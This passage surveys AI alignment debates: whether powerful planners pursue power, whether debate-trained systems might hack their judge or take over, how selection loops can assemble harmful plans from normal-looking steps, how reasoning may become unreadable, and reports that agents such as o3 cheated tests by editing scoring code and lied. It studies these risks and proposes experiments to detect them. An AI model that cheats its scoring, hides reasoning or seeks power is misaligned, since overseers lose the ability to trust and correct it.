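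Ngo proposed a planner that only solves hypothetical problems and never acts. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be noticeably less dangerous, but argued that the same planner, with its workings unchanged, would produce dangerous plans if someone described the real world to it as a hypothetical problem. He also doubted that training on hypothetical problems would reliably produce a system whose goals concerned only such problems.

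A theory of quantum gravity is not a plan, so this argument also needs a reason why a system that searches for equations would search for ways to gain power. Yudkowsky argues that general problem-solving skills carry over. Training a system to drive red cars well brings it very close to driving blue ones, and he thinks the same is true of hard science and other kinds of planning. A summary of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky adds that selecting for impressive plans doesn't determine which goals the plans serve, and that survival and power are useful for most goals.

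Gillen supports part of this argument in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*. He says that useful superhuman ability requires choosing actions based on a model of their consequences, since nothing else can overcome obstacles the system has never encountered. He used to disagree, partly because he gave too much weight to the best AI systems of the time.

Critics point out that a calculator can multiply two 100-digit numbers without trying to acquire a better processor. AlphaGo is a better example because it searches. It became far stronger than any human player, but its search covered only positions on a Go board. A search can therefore be powerful but narrow, at least when the rules of a game limit what it covers. Keeping a powerful search narrow may be much harder in a language model, which can write a plan for almost anything, especially if a program then carries out the plan.

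Ngo accepted that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much we can infer from this about earlier AI systems. Ngo expected the messy details of those systems' training to matter more, and thought that AI trained to answer questions could become very good at science before it became good at pursuing goals in the world. So they mostly disagree about how much science a system can do before its skills carry over to everything else.

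### Could weaker forms of trying be enough?

Rohin Shah thinks this gap could be large enough to be useful. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) records his discussion with Yudkowsky, with comments from Rob Bensinger and others. Bensinger described a range of ways a person might try to win an argument about gun control. At one end, the person gets angry and replies by reflex. A little further along, the person compares a few possible replies. At the far end, the person would consider any strategy, including taking over the world.

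Shah thinks AI could do very valuable work while only comparing replies, or the equivalent in another field. It would improve mainly by searching better among ordinary options, with better intuitions about which to try, and much less by considering more extreme ones. One critic objected that people already think this way and can't solve the problems we would want such an AI to solve. Shah agreed that a single person can't, but didn't think this showed that a much more efficient version of the same thinking would fail.

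The chess and Go programs fit Shah's view, because they improved greatly while their range of actions stayed the same. Yudkowsky's side can reply that the rules of those games enforced the limit, whereas nothing enforces it when an AI does research with a computer and an internet connection. Shah calls his view a story that current knowledge doesn't rule out, and he doesn't treat it as a reason to feel safe. He was asked about one version in which developers simply scale up AI systems that debate each other in front of a judge. He put the chance of catastrophe between 30% and 50%, and said his estimate was very unstable.

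Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks that new science needs something stronger, which he calls reinforcement learning on thoughts. A scientist has to choose what to think about next, and learns from experience which lines of thought are productive. An AI that learned this way would be trying to achieve something, and Byrnes worries about what its goal would be. If two such systems debated and were determined to win, they might think of hacking the judge. He later admitted that he had left out the possibility that an AI might try to win while keeping to the spirit of the rules.

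Byrnes compares the AI's attitude towards taking over the world to our attitude towards the spacing of pebbles on a pavement. Nobody cares whether two pebbles are an even number of centimetres apart, because nothing ever rewarded us for caring. An AI might likewise not care about taking over the world for its own sake, but might do it if that helped it win debates. Byrnes thinks there is an over 50% chance that simple debate training leads to destructive aims, so he and Shah disagree less than their arguments suggest.

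If Byrnes is right, a pure text predictor can't do new science, however often a program queries it. FunSearch's record cap set is some evidence against this. In Byrnes's terms, FunSearch's outer program did the selecting that a scientist learns to do internally. But that program could score each attempt exactly, which a physicist can't do when choosing among half-formed ideas. The proof systems of 2026 were all trained with reinforcement learning, so they fit his view without showing that this training is necessary.

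### Do human-like steps keep human-like aims?

A more hopeful view is that a loop of human-like reasoning steps keeps roughly human aims and stays readable to people. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that developers should get their models' abilities from language modelling alone. It accepts further training for helpfulness if that doesn't dramatically increase those abilities. Others add that written reasoning makes a model more capable while moving some of its computation from the network into text that people can inspect.

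Selection weakens this argument, even if every step comes from a pure text predictor. A comment in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* discusses systems that imitate a person but pick somewhat better actions than the person would on average. The commenter thinks this is safe in small amounts. Repeating it many times, though, may produce an AI that uses human-like behaviours for its own purposes.

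Suppose a harmful plan has twelve steps, and at each point one writer in ten would write the next step. A predictor that matches those writers has a one in a trillion chance of producing the whole plan. If a program generates 20 complete texts and picks the one with the highest score, the chance of getting this plan is at most 20 times as high, or one in 50 billion. Suppose the program instead generates 20 versions of every step and the harmful version always scores highest. At least one of the 20 versions is the harmful one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the chance of getting all twelve steps is about 21%.

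Each step would look normal to a reader, since a tenth of all writers would have written it. The same effect made the 40-step derivation feasible when a checker could test each step. A loop powerful enough to find a theory that no person would write can also assemble a plan that no person would carry out, and the score determines which it does.

The hopeful view also assumes that the people whose writing the model imitates have good aims, but the training text includes writing by fraudsters as well as physicists. The view is right, though, that when a program wraps a loop around a pure predictor, the score is in the program or the prompt, where anyone can read it. After reinforcement learning, whatever the model has come to pursue is instead spread across billions of weights.

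The reasoning can also become harder to read. Each written token still comes from a forward pass that nobody fully understands, and critics worry that reinforcement learning will teach models to encode information in the text without people noticing. Researchers at Meta have trained a model to replace its written steps, one at a time, with internal numbers. Such a model still reasons before it answers, but people can read much less of that reasoning.

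### Do AI agents pursue the score?

An AI agent that pursues its score will cheat when cheating scores better than doing the task. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, reported in 2025 that leading models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes cheated in its tests, for example by changing the code that scored them.

An agent that changes the scoring code is a mild version of Yudkowsky's example of a Go program that escapes onto other servers to win more games. Both go outside the task to get a better result, but the agent only has to edit a file within its reach, while the Go program would have to break into other computers. A few cases of cheating also can't show whether an agent would reach the same result from different starting points.

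People often call such behaviour reward hacking. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes objects to using the term for o3, which also lied and cheated in ordinary use. Reward hacking means getting a high reward during reinforcement learning in a way the developers didn't want, and a model gets no reward after training. o3 may have learned to cheat because cheating sometimes earned a reward in training, but Byrnes says we don't know whether this happened.

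AI agents are now usually trained with reinforcement learning and run in a loop that lets them keep trying, so when one cheats, its behaviour doesn't show which of the two is responsible. Researchers could separate these causes by testing the same network before and after reinforcement learning, each time with and without the loop. The tasks should have a shortcut that raises the score without solving the problem, such as a test file the agent can edit.

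| | One attempt | Loop with a score |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | How often human-like text cheats | Adds the effect of the loop |
| With reinforcement learning | Adds the effect of the training | Combines both |

The tasks would have to be easy enough for both versions to find the shortcut. Otherwise, a weaker model might appear honest only because it failed to cheat. The researchers should also apply Yudkowsky's blender test by blocking the shortcut in some runs and seeing whether the agent looks for another. To answer Byrnes's question, they could train one copy with a scoring program that rewards cheating and another with one that never rewards it.

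Researchers would also need to distinguish a network that aims for a high score from a loop that merely selects high-scoring attempts. Suppose a pure text predictor happens to exploit a fault in the scoring program once in every 1,000 attempts, and this earns the top score. A loop that makes 10,000 attempts will produce about ten of these exploits and almost certainly choose one, even though the network never tried to cheat. Showing the network its score in some runs and hiding it in others would help to tell the difference. If it cheats at the same rate per attempt either way, selection is the cause, and a better scoring program would fix the problem. If it cheats more when it can see the score, the network is using the score to decide what to write, and it might find ways to cheat a better scoring program too.
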